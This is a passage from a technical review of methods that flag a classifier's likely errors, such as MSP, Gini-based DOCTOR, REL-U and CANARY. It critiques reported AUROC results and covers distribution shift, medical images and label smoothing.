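Some AUROCs from the same experiments can't be correct. DOCTOR's beta version should have the same AUROC as MSP, but its AUROC is far lower on CIFAR-10 (68.5%) and also lower on CIFAR-100 (84.2%). Gini and MSP should also perform identically on the two-class IMDb film reviews, but Gini has an AUROC of 84.4% and MSP 83.7%. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the errors, Gini rejects 54.2% of the correct predictions and MSP 61.7%.

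The cause seems to lie in the calculation of AUROC. A program can calculate it exactly by trying every score in the test set as a threshold. Granese and colleagues instead tried evenly spaced thresholds between the lowest and highest scores. Their program could not distinguish two images whose scores lay between the same pair of thresholds, and most scores crowd together at the confident end. Their appendix gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 for different numbers of thresholds:

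| Thresholds | Gini | Beta version | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69.8 | 50.0 | 75.7 |
| 100 | 85.1 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| 1,000 | 91.3 | 66.5 | 92.5 |
| 10,000 | 93.7 | 68.5 | 93.9 |

The Gini scores are the same in every row, but their AUROC rises by 24 points as the thresholds get closer together. MSP has a higher AUROC than Gini in all four rows, by 0.2 points at 10,000 thresholds, whereas Gini leads by 0.2 points in the main results.

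For the main results, Granese and colleagues set thresholds 0.0001 apart across the range of each score. When the classifier is confident, the Gini score is about twice as large as one minus MSP. The same spacing therefore separates confident answers more finely under Gini, which probably explains its small lead.

Using too few thresholds doesn't fully explain the beta version's AUROC of 68.5%. In the same results, it rejected 18.6% of the right answers when it caught 95% of the errors. Beyond that point, the curve of errors caught against right answers rejected can't fall below 95%, so the area under it must be at least 0.95 × (1 − 0.186), or 77%. The reported AUROC is lower, so the calculation probably left out part of the curve. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, suspect that the cause is the limited number of thresholds combined with the different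 scales of the beta version and MSP. They avoid the problem in their own experiments by trying every possible threshold.

The same flaw affects DOCTOR's most impressive results on text. For Amazon reviews of fashion products, again with 95% of the errors caught, Gini rejected 27.1% of the right answers and MSP rejected 50.1%. But the beta version, which must tie with MSP, rejected only 26.3%. The apparent halving of false alarms therefore can't be evidence for using every probability.

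Granese and colleagues also tested the methods on artificial data, where a classifier had to separate two overlapping clouds of points. When the clouds overlapped heavily, both versions of DOCTOR had an AUROC of 78% and MSP had 70%. They attribute the difference to information that MSP discards, but MSP discards no information when there are only two classes.

The calculation thus produced a gap of 0.7 points on the film reviews, where the true gap is zero, so the gaps of 0.1 and 0.2 points on the CIFAR sets are not evidence that Gini is better. These gaps could also be due to chance. The CIFAR-10 classifier made only about 500 errors, so by a standard approximation each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Much of this sampling error cancels when comparing two scores on the same images, but only a paired test could show whether such a small difference is real.

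### Altering the image and the temperature

Granese and colleagues obtained larger gains by altering each image before scoring it. They calculated how the Gini score changes with each pixel value, moved each value by 0.00035 in the direction that raises the score, and ran the classifier again. This requires access to the network's internals and takes several times as much computation as an ordinary prediction. The beta version can use the same procedure with MSP. The table compares AUROCs with and without the alteration.

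| Images | Gini, original image | Gini, altered image | MSP, altered image, T = 1.5 | MSP, original image, T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 87.4 | 87.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 84.9 | 86.1 | 85.3 | 84.9 |
| SVHN | 92.3 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.3 |

Gini's temperature was 1 throughout, so its gain of 0.7 to 1.2 points comes entirely from the alteration. The last column shows ODIN, an MSP-based method that is the main competitor in the DOCTOR experiments. ODIN normally alters the image too, but Granese and colleagues set its alteration to zero after a search over settings. Their comparison therefore uses altered images for DOCTOR and unaltered ones for ODIN.

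When both scores use altered images, Gini leads MSP by 0.2 to 0.8 points. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the temperatures differ and the AUROCs come from the same flawed calculation. The researchers also tried 24 sizes of alteration and 11 temperatures and chose settings that worked well on the test sets, so the gains may be smaller on new images.

### Learned weights for pairs of classes

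The relative-uncertainty score of Dadalto and colleagues, REL-U, replaces Gini's equal treatment of all pairs of classes with a learned distance, or weight, for each pair. The formula is

s = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢpⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the weight for classes i and j, and dᵢᵢ is zero.

The method looks for weights that make the score high on errors and low on right answers in a set of labelled images, while limiting the overall size of the weights and allowing none to be negative. The solution is a formula, so no gradual training is necessary. Apart from a scaling constant that doesn't affect the ranking, it is

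dᵢⱼ = max(0, λ × Eᵢⱼ − (1 − λ) × Rᵢⱼ)

Eᵢⱼ is the average of pᵢpⱼ over the errors, Rᵢⱼ is its average over the right answers, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two groups.

Suppose the product of the predicted probabilities for cat and dog averages 0.10 among errors and 0.01 among correct predictions. With λ = 0.5, the weight for that pair is 0.045. If the averages for cat and truck are 0.002 and 0.001, the weight is 0.0005. An output of 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog has the same Gini score, 0.32, as an output of 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for truck, but its REL-U score is 90 times higher.

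Dadalto and colleagues write that hundreds or a few thousand labelled images are enough to fit REL-U's weights. But the number of weights grows from 45 for ten classes to 4,950 for a hundred and 499,500 for a thousand. Errors are also scarce, since a classifier with 95% accuracy makes only about 50 in 1,000 images. When the formula sets every weight to zero, REL-U falls back on Gini. With two classes there is only one weight, so REL-U can't improve on the ranking by Gini or MSP.

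The next table gives the percentage of errors an operator would accept with the threshold set to accept 95% of correct predictions, so lower is better. The tuned methods used labelled images to choose a temperature and an alteration of the image, while the plain methods used a temperature of 1 and no alteration. DenseNet and ResNet are two types of convolutional network, trained here with standard cross-entropy.

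| Classifier and images | MSP, plain | Gini, plain | REL-U, plain | MSP, tuned (ODIN) | Gini, tuned | REL-U, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 32.7 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 24.5 | 21.5 | 18.3 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 25.8 | 24.3 | 26.2 | 19.4 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 42.9 | 40.0 | 40.6 | 38.3 | 34.9 | 32.7 |

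Most of Gini's apparent advantage over MSP in the main comparison by Dadalto and colleagues comes from tuning, because they compare untuned MSP with tuned versions of the other methods. On CIFAR-10 with DenseNet, tuned Gini is 11 points better than MSP, but untuned Gini, which they report in a separate test of calibration, is only 1.6 points better. Across the four rows, untuned Gini leads by 0.7 to 2.9 points, while the MSP results have a standard deviation of 2.0 to 4.8 points between random splits of the data.

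The learned weights didn't help on their own either. Plain REL-U accepted slightly more errors than plain Gini in all four rows. After tuning, it matched or outperformed Gini, but the methods' AUROCs remained similar, so the benefit was mostly confined to this one threshold. The benefit could also disappear with a different training method. On a DenseNet trained on blended pairs of CIFAR-10 images, tuned REL-U accepted 37.6% of the errors, compared with 24.5% for tuned Gini.

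REL-U had a large advantage on one ImageNet classifier, where it accepted 51.7% of the errors and Gini accepted 76.0%. This classifier was very badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.41. Ordinary temperature scaling, which uses a single temperature, gave Gini most of the improvement that REL-U had gained from its learned weights. After scaling, Gini accepted 55.4% of the errors and REL-U accepted 53.0%.

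### Comparisons across many classifiers

ImageNet classifiers usually have 1,000 classes, so the smaller probabilities can matter more than they do on CIFAR-10. Cattelan and Silva compared the scores on 84 ImageNet classifiers, with 45,000 test images and ten random splits of the data. They measured a normalized AURC, which is 0 for an ideal ordering and 1 for a random one on every classifier. The excess AURC of a random ordering varies between classifiers.

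Cattelan and Silva counted only improvements over MSP of more than 0.01. Neither Gini nor entropy achieved one on any of the 84 classifiers. The margin score did on some, and its average gain over all 84 was 0.020. Results for two of the classifiers show when the choice of score matters. "Tuned" means that they chose the temperature with the lowest AURC on 5,000 labelled images.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | EfficientNet-V2-XL, tuned | VGG16 | VGG16, tuned |
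|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Gini | 0.449 | 0.196 | 0.186 | 0.184 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.194 | 0.197 | 0.184 |
| Margin | 0.382 | 0.196 | 0.190 | 0.189 |

On VGG16, an older and less accurate network, the scores differ little and MSP is best. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, all four perform poorly, and those that give more weight to unlikely classes do worse. Entropy is worst, Gini is slightly behind MSP, and the margin score, which ignores everything below the top two classes, is best. Cattelan and Silva suggest that some classifiers give too much probability to the least likely classes. If so, the information that MSP discards is mostly noise, which counters DOCTOR's argument for using it.

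Tuning the temperature more than halves the normalized AURC on EfficientNet-V2-XL and almost removes the differences between the scores. A similar pattern holds on average over the 84 classifiers, where the gain over untuned MSP is 0.058 for both tuned MSP and tuned Gini, 0.059 for tuned entropy and 0.056 for the tuned margin score. Tuning the temperature therefore matters much more than the choice of score.

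Kalita and Singh published a newer comparison in October 2026. They took four convolutional networks and three vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet, froze their weights and trained a new last layer for each of four image sets: CIFAR-10, STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes), Intel-Scene (landscapes and streets) and OCTMNIST (retinal scans). They used the logit margin, the gap between the two largest logits, instead of the margin score. The table gives average AUROCs.

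| Networks and images | MSP | Logit margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 87.3 |
| Convolutional, STL-10 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 94.0 |
| Convolutional, Intel-Scene | 89.2 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Convolutional, OCTMNIST | 77.8 | 77.3 | 78.2 |
| Transformers, all four sets | 89.1 | 89.5 | 87.8 |

Entropy is about one point behind MSP on the three sets of ordinary photographs and 0.4 points ahead on the retinal scans in OCTMNIST. However, OCTMNIST is only partly a test of unchanged data, because its four classes are equally common in the test set, while almost half of the training scans show a normal retina and only 8% show drusen, a type of deposit.

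The scores can still help detect errors among very confident answers. In a typical run, about 600 images had an MSP of at least 0.90, and the classifier got 15 of them wrong. Within this group, the logit margin had an AUROC of 77.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen right one about 77% of the time.

Kalita and Singh also tested whether an answer is more likely to be wrong if it changes when the image is slightly altered, such as by a two-degree rotation or slight blurring. Their consistency score averaged an AUROC of 81.9% on the convolutional networks, against 87.6% for MSP, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among images with similar logit margins, the alterations moved the logits of right and wrong answers by nearly the same amount. Whether an answer changed depended mainly on how close the top two classes were before the alteration,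 which the original output already shows.

Averaging the probabilities over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of an image worked better than ordinary MSP. On 14 networks trained directly on CIFAR-10, the averaged confidence had an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 92.0% for MSP.

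## Comparisons when the images change

A classifier in use often receives images unlike those it was trained on. When the images are blurred or noisy, or show new subtypes of known classes, MSP still ranks errors about as well as most alternatives. Other scores are often better at detecting images from classes the classifier never learned. Scores computed from the network's internal values, or from repeated predictions on altered copies of the image, have so far brought only small gains or gains limited to particular kinds of change.

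### Kinds of change

Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the possible changes with a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. Noise, blur or fog corrupts a picture of an ape without changing its class. A picture may also show a new subtype, such as a species of ape absent from the training images, and the right answer is still "ape". Or it may show a new class, such as a meerkat or a house number, in which case any answer the classifier gives is wrong.

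Out-of-distribution detection aims to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. This differs from finding errors, because a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. Suppose the classifier gets 950 of 1,000 clear photographs right and 700 of 1,000 foggy ones. A perfect fog detector would flag all the foggy photographs, including the 700 the classifier got right, and miss the 50 errors on clear ones. Its AUROC for finding errors would be 72%.

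When images come from new classes, every one of them is an error, so detecting errors and detecting out-of-distribution images are nearly the same task. The tasks still differ on familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, because the usual tests of out-of-distribution detection count accepting those images as correct. Jaeger and colleagues exclude these misclassified familiar images when they measure performance on new classes.

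### The FD-Shifts comparison

FD-Shifts covers six image sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, BREEDS, iWildCam (wildlife photographs from automatic cameras) and CAMELYON (tissue images with and without tumours). Jaeger and colleagues treated new camera sites and new hospitals as new subtypes. They applied 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths to the CIFAR images. To test new classes, they held out some classes during training or gave a classifier images from another set.

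They compared MSP and entropy with several other scores:

- The maximum logit is the largest logit before the softmax. Unlike MSP, it changes when all logits fall together, which can happen with unfamiliar images.
- Monte Carlo dropout averages the output over 50 runs.
- ConfidNet is an addition to the network that learns to estimate the probability given to the true class.
- The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's internal values lie from the nearest class average, with more weight on directions in which the training images vary little.

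The first table gives AURC × 1,000 for convolutional networks, so lower is better. The dropout column uses the MSP of the averaged output.

| Test images | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Dropout | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, ordinary | 62.3 | 62.7 | 90.2 | 52.6 | 143 |
| iWildCam, new sites | 69.5 | 69.9 | 87.8 | 65.9 | 144 |
| BREEDS, new subtypes | 175 | 174 | 188 | 173 | 176 |
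| CAMELYON, new hospital | 143 | 143 | 143 | 151 | 132 |
| CIFAR-100, new subtypes | 230 | 234 | 233 | 217 | 232 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 308 | 312 | 269 | 290 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 images | 226 | 225 | 221 | 226 | 224 |
| CIFAR-100 classifier, TinyImageNet images | 321 | 289 | 270 | 318 | 285 |

The maximum logit was clearly worse than MSP on wildlife photographs and corrupted CIFAR-100 images, but better in the last two rows, where the classes were new. Entropy followed the same pattern on the CIFAR-100 classifier. Jaeger and colleagues did not test Gini, but it lies between entropy and MSP in the Rényi family, which suggests that its results would usually fall between those of the other two.

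The second table gives results for vision transformers, the only networks on which they tested the Mahalanobis distance.

| Test images | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Dropout | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS, new subtypes | 105 | 105 | 120 | 108 | 159 |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | 62.5 | 62.5 | 61.0 | 304 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.77 | 9.75 | 10.4 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifier, CIFAR-10 images | 238 | 236 | 226 | 240 | 219 |
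| SVHN classifier, CIFAR-100 images | 53.2 | 53.1 | 52.0 | 52.7 | 49.2 |

The Mahalanobis distance was best on the new classes in the last two rows but did much worse than MSP on new subtypes and corrupted images. An operator who expects new classes to be the only change might therefore prefer it, though few operators can be sure of that.

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats a softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. They count the MSP of a dropout average as such a baseline, although it requires running the network 50 times per image instead of once. The tissue images are an exception, because ConfidNet had a lower AURC than MSP both at the new hospital and on images from the original hospitals, where it scored 5.04 against 10.1. Results on this set varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues used ten runs instead of the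 usual five.

AURC also depends on how many errors the classifier makes, so these tables don't measure ranking alone. For example, ConfidNet ranked errors better than dropout on the ordinary CIFAR sets, but dropout had the lower AURC on both because training with it made the classifier more accurate. With vision transformers, dropout raised AURC from 62.5 to 304 at the new hospital, so it is not a safe default even where the extra computation is feasible.

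Dropout also provides a measure of how much the 50 outputs differ, called mutual information. In theory, mutual information should identify unfamiliar images, while the average entropy of the 50 outputs should identify ambiguous ones. But average entropy did better on iWildCam classes held out of training, with an AURC of 175 against 218 for mutual information. Jaeger and colleagues found no reliable distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty.

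Even the best available score can be of little use. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests withholding the least confident 10% of classifications of satellite images. As the changes to the images became more severe, the gain in accuracy from doing so fell to zero. For the most overconfident networks it became negative, meaning that the withheld classifications were right more often than the accepted ones.

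### What MSP leaves out

The vision transformer ViT-B/16 represents each image by 768 numbers, called features, just before its last layer. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Shin and Kim point out that MSP then reduces all this information to a single number. For any image, MSP rises fastest in one direction in the space of features. Small steps in any of the 767 independent directions at right angles to it leave MSP practically unchanged.

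Suppose a classifier has two features, a and b, and two classes whose logits differ by 2a − b. Images with features (1, 0) and (2, 2) both have a logit gap of 2 and an MSP of 0.88. The second image would have the same MSP even if it were far from every training image.

The figure 767 makes the problem look larger than it is. Any smooth single-number score has the same property, even a perfect estimate of the chance of error. The direction MSP responds to also varies from image to image, so larger changes in the other directions can affect it. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the argument is local and shows only where extra information might be found. They also note that ViT-B/16's 1,000 logits can preserve all 768 features, in which case the information is lost when MSP reduces the logits to one number, not in the last layer.

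Many existing methods measure the distance between an image's features and those of the training images, but most find errors less well than MSP. To find out why, Shin and Kim varied three design choices separately: which directions to use, how to measure distance, and whether to compare an image with all training images or only with those of its predicted class. The last choice mattered most. It changed the AUROC by 5.6 points when they used the distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with MSP.

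The distance score and MSP flag many of the same images. If an image's features lie halfway between those of cats and dogs, it is far from a typical cat, but the classifier also gives "cat" a low probability, so the distance adds no information beyond MSP. The distance is more likely to help when an image has features that clearly indicate a cat but is unusual in ways that hardly affect the choice between classes.

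### How CANARY combines distance and confidence

CANARY, which Shin and Kim published in October 2026, looks for such unusual features without retraining the classifier. It works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on its training images and keep the features of those it classifies correctly.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the 512 directions in which these features vary most, and remove them. For ViT-B/16 this leaves a residual in the other 256 directions.
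3. Store the residuals separately for each class.
4. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest stored residual of the predicted class.
5. Convert the distance and the MSP into percentiles by comparing them with those of correctly classified validation images. Call the results s_r and s_m. Each is near zero when the image is unusually distant or the answer unusually unconfident.
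6. Combine the two as S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, where a higher S means a more trustworthy answer.

The weight w comes from unchanged validation images, with no examples of the corruptions or other changes introduced later. It was 0.95 for ViT-B/16, which gives MSP almost all the weight, and 0.70 for the convolutional network EfficientNet-B4.

Suppose one answer has s_m = 0.4 and s_r = 0.01, which means fairly high confidence but very unusual features. Another has s_m = 0.1 and s_r = 0.5. With w = 0.70, their scores are −2.02 and −1.82, so CANARY ranks the second answer as more reliable, although MSP ranks the first higher. With w = 0.95, the scores are −1.10 and −2.22, so CANARY also ranks the first higher.

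Shin and Kim argue that the distance adds information to MSP because they remove the main directions. Their results support this step less than they support the comparison with the predicted class. On the transformer Swin-B, where CANARY raised AUROC by 0.0079, the combined score's AUROC changed by less than 0.001 when they varied the number of removed directions between zero and 512. Removing directions mostly saves memory on Swin-B.

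### CANARY's results

Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet classifiers on 77 image sets each, for a total of 385 conditions. Seventy-five of the sets were made by applying 15 types of corruption at five strengths. The other two were ImageNet-A (unaltered photographs that are hard for classifiers) and ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions). All the images belong to classes the classifiers had learned, so the tests don't cover new classes.

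CANARY matched or beat MSP on excess AURC in 382 conditions and on AUROC in 379. Its AUROC was never more than 0.0002 below MSP's, a difference within the variation between random seeds. It had the best excess AURC of all 20 methods in 308 conditions. The table gives AUROCs, with the classifiers ordered by how well MSP ranks errors on unchanged images. The Gini averages for ResNet-50 and Swin-B were calculated from separate results for each group of changes.

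| Classifier | MSP, unchanged images | MSP, changed images | Gini, changed images | CANARY, changed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.8537 | 0.8514 | 0.8545 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.8389 | 0.8391 | 0.8401 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.8531 | 0.8520 | 0.8576 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.8298 | 0.8246 | 0.8377 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.8318 | 0.8286 | 0.8406 |

Gini was slightly worse than MSP on four of the five classifiers. It matched or beat MSP on excess AURC in only 64 of the 385 conditions, and its AUROC was as much as 0.0318 lower. On ImageNet-R, Gini had a higher AUROC than MSP for all five classifiers, but never by more than 0.0018. Using every class probability therefore gives Gini no general advantage over MSP when the images change.

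CANARY's gain grows from 0.0008 at the top of the table to 0.0088 at the bottom, so it helps most where MSP is weakest. Shin and Kim checked this with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in their final training. The version with the better MSP ranking gained 0.08 percentage points, and the other gained 0.42. The gains were largest on natural image changes rather than artificial corruptions. For EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R, AUROC rose from 0.8133 to 0.8413.

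On ViT-B/16 the average gain is practically negligible, at only eight more correctly ordered pairs of answers out of every 10,000. The gains on weaker classifiers are more useful, but tuning the temperature may be an easier way to get them. Cattelan and Silva found that it greatly improved the poor ranking of another EfficientNet. Shin and Kim did not test MSP with a tuned temperature, so it is unclear how much CANARY would add to it.

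Feature distances can be unreliable when used without MSP. The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.8070 on ConvNeXt-B but 0.4231 on ViT-B/16, which is worse than random. CANARY's small weight on distance protects it from failures of this size. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, CANARY matched or beat MSP in 136 of 150 conditions, but fDBD, a score based on distances to the boundaries between classes, had a higher average AUROC than CANARY on both networks.

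For ViT-B/16, CANARY needs about 0.6 GB of stored features. On a consumer graphics card, it adds about 50 microseconds per image, or less than 2 microseconds per image in batches. It also needs the training images and access to the network's internal values, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only class probabilities. CANARY can't detect a wrong answer when the image's features are typical of the wrong class.

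### Checking answers on altered copies

Altered copies of an image are another possible source of information. Kalita and Singh's consistency score combines the share of answers that stay the same under six alterations (rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression) with the average change in confidence. The score was slower than MSP. It was also worse at finding errors in ordinary images, and their theory explains why.

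Suppose the predicted class leads its closest rival by γ logits, and an alteration changes the logits by the amounts Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on. For the answer to change, the fall in the top logit and the rise in a rival's logit must add up to at least γ. The sum of two numbers is never more than √2 times the square root of the sum of their squares, so a changed answer implies

γ ≤ √2 × √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + …)

If the top class leads by 3 logits, and altering the image lowers its logit by 1 and raises one rival's by 1, the lead shrinks by at most 2, so the predicted class can't change.

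The original output already contains the lead, so consistency can add information only if the alterations affect right and wrong answers differently when their original logits are the same. On ordinary images, the effects hardly differed.

The inequality also provides a guarantee of stability that requires no labels. Kalita and Singh measured its right side for a set of unlabelled images, took the largest value over the six alterations for each image, and set a threshold that about 5% of these values exceeded. For a new image from the same source, the chance that the lead is above this threshold and the classifier's answer still changes is then at most 5%. In 84 runs, an average of 23.2% of images had a lead above the threshold, and at most 0.3% of the images in any run did so and still had their answer change. The classifier was right on 98.9% of the images above the threshold and 82.6%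 of the rest. However, the guarantee does not cover correctness, and fewer than 1% of corrupted images had a lead above the threshold.

Corruption can distort a network's original output, so consistency has more chance to help on corrupted images. Kalita and Singh tested 14 CIFAR-10 networks on 19 corruptions at five strengths. Overall, consistency had an AUROC of 82.8%, slightly below MSP at 83.5%, Gini at 83.6% and entropy at 83.7%. On the four kinds of noise, however, it beat the logit margin by 5 to 11 points. Average confidence on those images was 38 points above accuracy. Blurring removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. A score based on blurring alone had an AUROC of 87.8% on noisy images, compared with 75.3% for the logit margin.

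To use this in practice, an operator would have to learn how much weight to give consistency beside confidence. The benefit depended heavily on which labelled examples Kalita and Singh used to learn the weights:

| Labelled examples used | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 13 points |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 6.7 points |
| Ordinary images only | 0.9 points |
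| Corruptions other than noise | 0.2 points |

AUROC fell by 4.6 points when the weights were instead learned from the other families of corruption and tested on blurred images. Consistency is therefore useful mainly when the kind of change is known and labelled examples of it exist.

Consistency also helped against deliberate attacks that make a wrong answer very confident. With the weakest attack, it separated attacked images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 82.9%, compared with 37.0% for MSP. MSP did worse than random because the classifier was more confident on the attacked images than on the ordinary ones. An attacker who also makes the wrong answer stable can evade the consistency check. In one test, this reduced the AUROC of consistency to 9%, but the share of attacks that changed the classifier's answer also fell, from 98% to 6%.

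Kalita and Singh also tried an ensemble that needs little extra compute, in which five separately trained last layers share the rest of the network. Its MSP had an AUROC of 85.4%, compared with 85.1% for a single last layer. Ensembles of complete networks are more varied and may do better, but they multiply the compute needed for both training and prediction.

### Medical images

The frequency of each condition can also differ between a medical classifier's training images and the images it is later used on. In OCTMNIST, for example, drusen scans make up about 8% of the training set but 25% of the test set. One of Kalita and Singh's networks recognized only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers were as stable under small alterations as its other answers. A standard correction adds ln(new share / training share) to each class's logit. For drusen, this is ln(0.25/0.08), or about 1.14.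 Across their networks, the correction raised the share of drusen scans recognized from 14% to 53%. It requires an estimate of the new shares, which may be hard to obtain, and it was less effective when Kalita and Singh estimated the shares from unlabelled images.

Even when the images did not change, Bernhardt et al., in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, found that none of the advanced confidence scores consistently beat a simple softmax baseline. They compared nine scores on six medical image sets. A 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz and colleagues, cited by Kalita and Singh, did include changed images, and no single score was best throughout. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) compares 24 methods on a separate task, detecting unfamiliar images, using 14 medical image sets. Conclusions from everyday photographs did not hold for these sets, so a method's success on ImageNet is weak evidence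 that it will work in a hospital.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether errors can be revealed by heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced an answer. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network judged up to 12 findings separately as present or absent. The researchers measured confidence as the distance between a finding's logit and its decision threshold, and scored each heat map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest. The table shows how well each measure separated false alarms from correct detections for one network, DenseNet-121.

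| Test site | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 64.6 | 48.4 |
| Stanford | 60.7 | 48.7 |
| Hanoi | 68.5 | 61.8 |

These values are much lower than those for everyday photographs, partly because they cover only the findings that the network reported as present, which leaves out all the easy negative cases. Confidence predicted errors no worse in Hanoi than at the training hospital, but five radiologists labeled the Hanoi images, while the training hospital's labels came from written reports, so the labels may account for some of the difference.

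The heat maps added almost nothing to confidence. Chapagai and colleagues used data from the training hospital to fit a score that combined the heat map with confidence and with agreement between altered copies of the X-ray. Adding the heat map lowered AUROC by 2.3 points in Hanoi. Concentrated maps had been slightly more common with wrong answers at the training hospital, so the combined score treated them as a sign of error, but in Hanoi they were more common with right answers. Confidence was more useful, since keeping only the more confident half of the reported findings in Hanoi reduced the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%.

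In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) examined whether temperature scaling remains safe at a new hospital. They trained two networks on Stanford X-rays, used 202 Stanford images to fit each network a separate temperature for each of two conditions, and tested the results on X-rays from another hospital system. All four temperatures were below 1, which raises confidence. Average confidence in wrong answers rose in every case, for example from 0.721 to 0.764 for one network's answers about fluid around the lungs, while calibration error hardly changed.

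They regard this as a safety problem, and it could be one if a doctor reads the confidence as the chance that the answer is right. But a temperature below 1 also raises confidence in right answers. Because each decision here has only two possible outcomes, an operator who withholds the least confident 20% of answers about a condition would withhold the same ones with or without scaling.

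## Experiments on training and on repairs to the scores

Two networks with about the same accuracy can differ greatly in how well MSP ranks their errors. Much of the difference comes from training. Label smoothing, a common way of raising accuracy, worsens the rankings from Gini and entropy as much as those from MSP. Rescaling the logits after training repairs most of the damage and has far more effect than switching between the four scores.

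### Similar accuracy, different rankings

The table shows five of the ImageNet classifiers that Cattelan and Silva tested. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | AUROC of MSP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RegNetX-1.6GF | 79.7 | 79.9 |
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | 80.2 | 88.2 |
| ViT-B/16, trained differently | 81.1 | 85.6 |
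| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 85.6 | 77.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | 87.1 | 88.5 |

The two ViT-B/16 networks have the same architecture, so the 2.6-point difference between them must come from training. RegNetX-1.6GF is a convolutional network, so its eight-point deficit against the first vision transformer could come from its architecture.

*What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) is the largest survey of such differences and covers 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public collections. The AUROC of MSP ranged from 77% to 88%, with a median of 85%. Its rank correlation with accuracy was only 0.03, so MSP did not generally rank predictions better in more accurate networks. One vision transformer could classify 47% of the images with 99% accuracy, while EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage.

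To look for causes, Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed in a single training technique. Distillation, which trains a network to reproduce the output probabilities of another network (the teacher), helped most. It usually improved both AUROC and calibration, even when the teacher was worse at both. The researchers could not explain why. One possibility is that the teacher's output spreads probability more widely on ambiguous images, which ordinary labels can't do.

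The best networks in the survey were all vision transformers, but similar architectures trained with other methods produced much weaker rankings. The amount of training data did not explain the difference either, since a large transformer trained on four billion images had an AUROC of 87.7%, while ViT-L/16 reached 88.5% with far less data.

Monte Carlo dropout lowered AUROC in the survey. However, Galil and colleagues scored the dropout runs by entropy and the ordinary runs by MSP, so some of the decrease may come from the difference in scoring.

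### How label smoothing works

In ordinary training, the target for each image is a probability of 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing takes a small share α of the target probability and divides it equally among all C classes:

target for class i = (1 − α) × yᵢ + α/C

Here yᵢ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss on a training image is lowest when the labelled class's logit is ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, higher than each of the others. The network therefore can't keep lowering its training loss by scaling up its logits, and this often makes it slightly more accurate on new images.

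Smoothing damages the ranking because real networks fit some images much better than others. If a network learned its smoothed targets perfectly, its MSP would be (1 − α) × q + α/C, where q is the true probability of the most likely class. That value rises with q, so every answer would be less confident but the ranking would stay the same.

### Why smoothing can damage the ranking

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trace the damage to the gradients, which determine how each training step changes the logits. For a class with true probability qₖ and output pₖ, the upward push on its logit is:

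- ordinary training: qₖ − pₖ
- label smoothing: (1 − α)qₖ + α/C − pₖ

Subtracting the second from the first shows that smoothing pushes the logit down by an extra α(qₖ − 1/C). For the predicted class, qₖ is 1 − r, where r is the chance that the answer is wrong, so the extra downward push is

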